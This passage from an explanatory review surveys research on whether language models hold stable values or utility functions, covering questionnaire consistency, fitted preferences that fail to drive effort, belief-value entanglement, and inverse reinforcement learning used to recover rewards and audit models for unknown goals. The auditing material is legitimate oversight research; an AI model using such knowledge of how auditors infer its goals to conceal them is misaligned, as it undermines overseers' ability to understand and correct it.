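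Other work finds much less stability. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), models' answers to questionnaires about values shift with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the answer options. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how researchers asked about them. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers across five runs on more than half of the queries in an emoji-prediction test, though they were stable on mathematics. Choosing an emoji is only loosely related to having a value. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o's fitted rankings changed little across seven languages, misspelt prompts and different labels for the options. These findings are compatible because an average over many answers can be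 steady while single answers vary.

### Preferences that do not carry over

A utility function that predicts other choices of the same kind may still fail to predict anything else a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models and predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

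Judges who didn't know which outcome the models had been offered preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference. The models could write better, since judges preferred the work that followed a direct appeal for effort 76.8 per cent of the time. The models also did worse work when the outcome would help a harmful cause. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, and preferences might matter more when a model acts over a long period than when it writes one essay. But for the models they tested, the fitted utilities described how the models answered a type of question and did not work as goals.

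A model's beliefs are as hard to separate from its values as a commuter's are. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) studied models that had to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. A model that diagnoses the illness may think the probability is 0.6 and treat a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, or it may think the probability is 0.3 and treat a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. In the second case, ruling out the illness has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, against 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing it.

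Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model for its probability separately, then used the noisily rational rule to infer the costs. Together, the stated probabilities and inferred costs matched 61 to 82 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. The costs that the models reported when asked directly matched only 24 to 58 per cent.

The researchers then gave the models the correct probabilities. If the models' beliefs and values were separate, this should have changed only the beliefs. But predictions that held the inferred costs fixed had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement in decisions. When the researchers let the costs change as well, the correlation rose to 0.75. The new information seemed to change the models' values too, as if telling the commuter about the train had also changed how much they liked the bus. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)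 cautions that the results of tests of this general kind vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, so the tests can help diagnose a trained system but don't show that it has a stable utility function.

### Recovering the reward behind a model

Another way to look for a hidden utility function is to apply inverse reinforcement learning to the language model itself. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, then inferred a reward from the models' outputs. The inferred reward classified text as toxic or not with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85 per cent.

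This was an easy case because the researchers knew what they were looking for. They fitted the reward function by contrasting non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the original, so the examples were already labeled by the trait they were looking for. An auditor searching for an unknown goal would have no such labels.

*IR³* (2026) describes a method that needs less guidance. It trains a network to pick out one response from the trained model among several from the original model. The network's scores estimate how much more probable training has made each response, much like the implicit reward in preference optimisation, but in a separate network that researchers can inspect. A reward of this kind exists for any two models that can produce the same responses, so we learn as little from its existence as from the commuter's reward for doing whatever they do. It is informative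 if it is simple or predicts responses to new prompts. Several rewards can also fit the same behaviour, so *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over rewards. The spread of the distribution shows how much uncertainty about the reward remains once the behaviour is known.

Even a perfectly recovered reward would describe the trained system, not the person who trained it. If the misinformed commuter had supplied the ratings, the reward would still mix their wish for speed with their false belief about the train.
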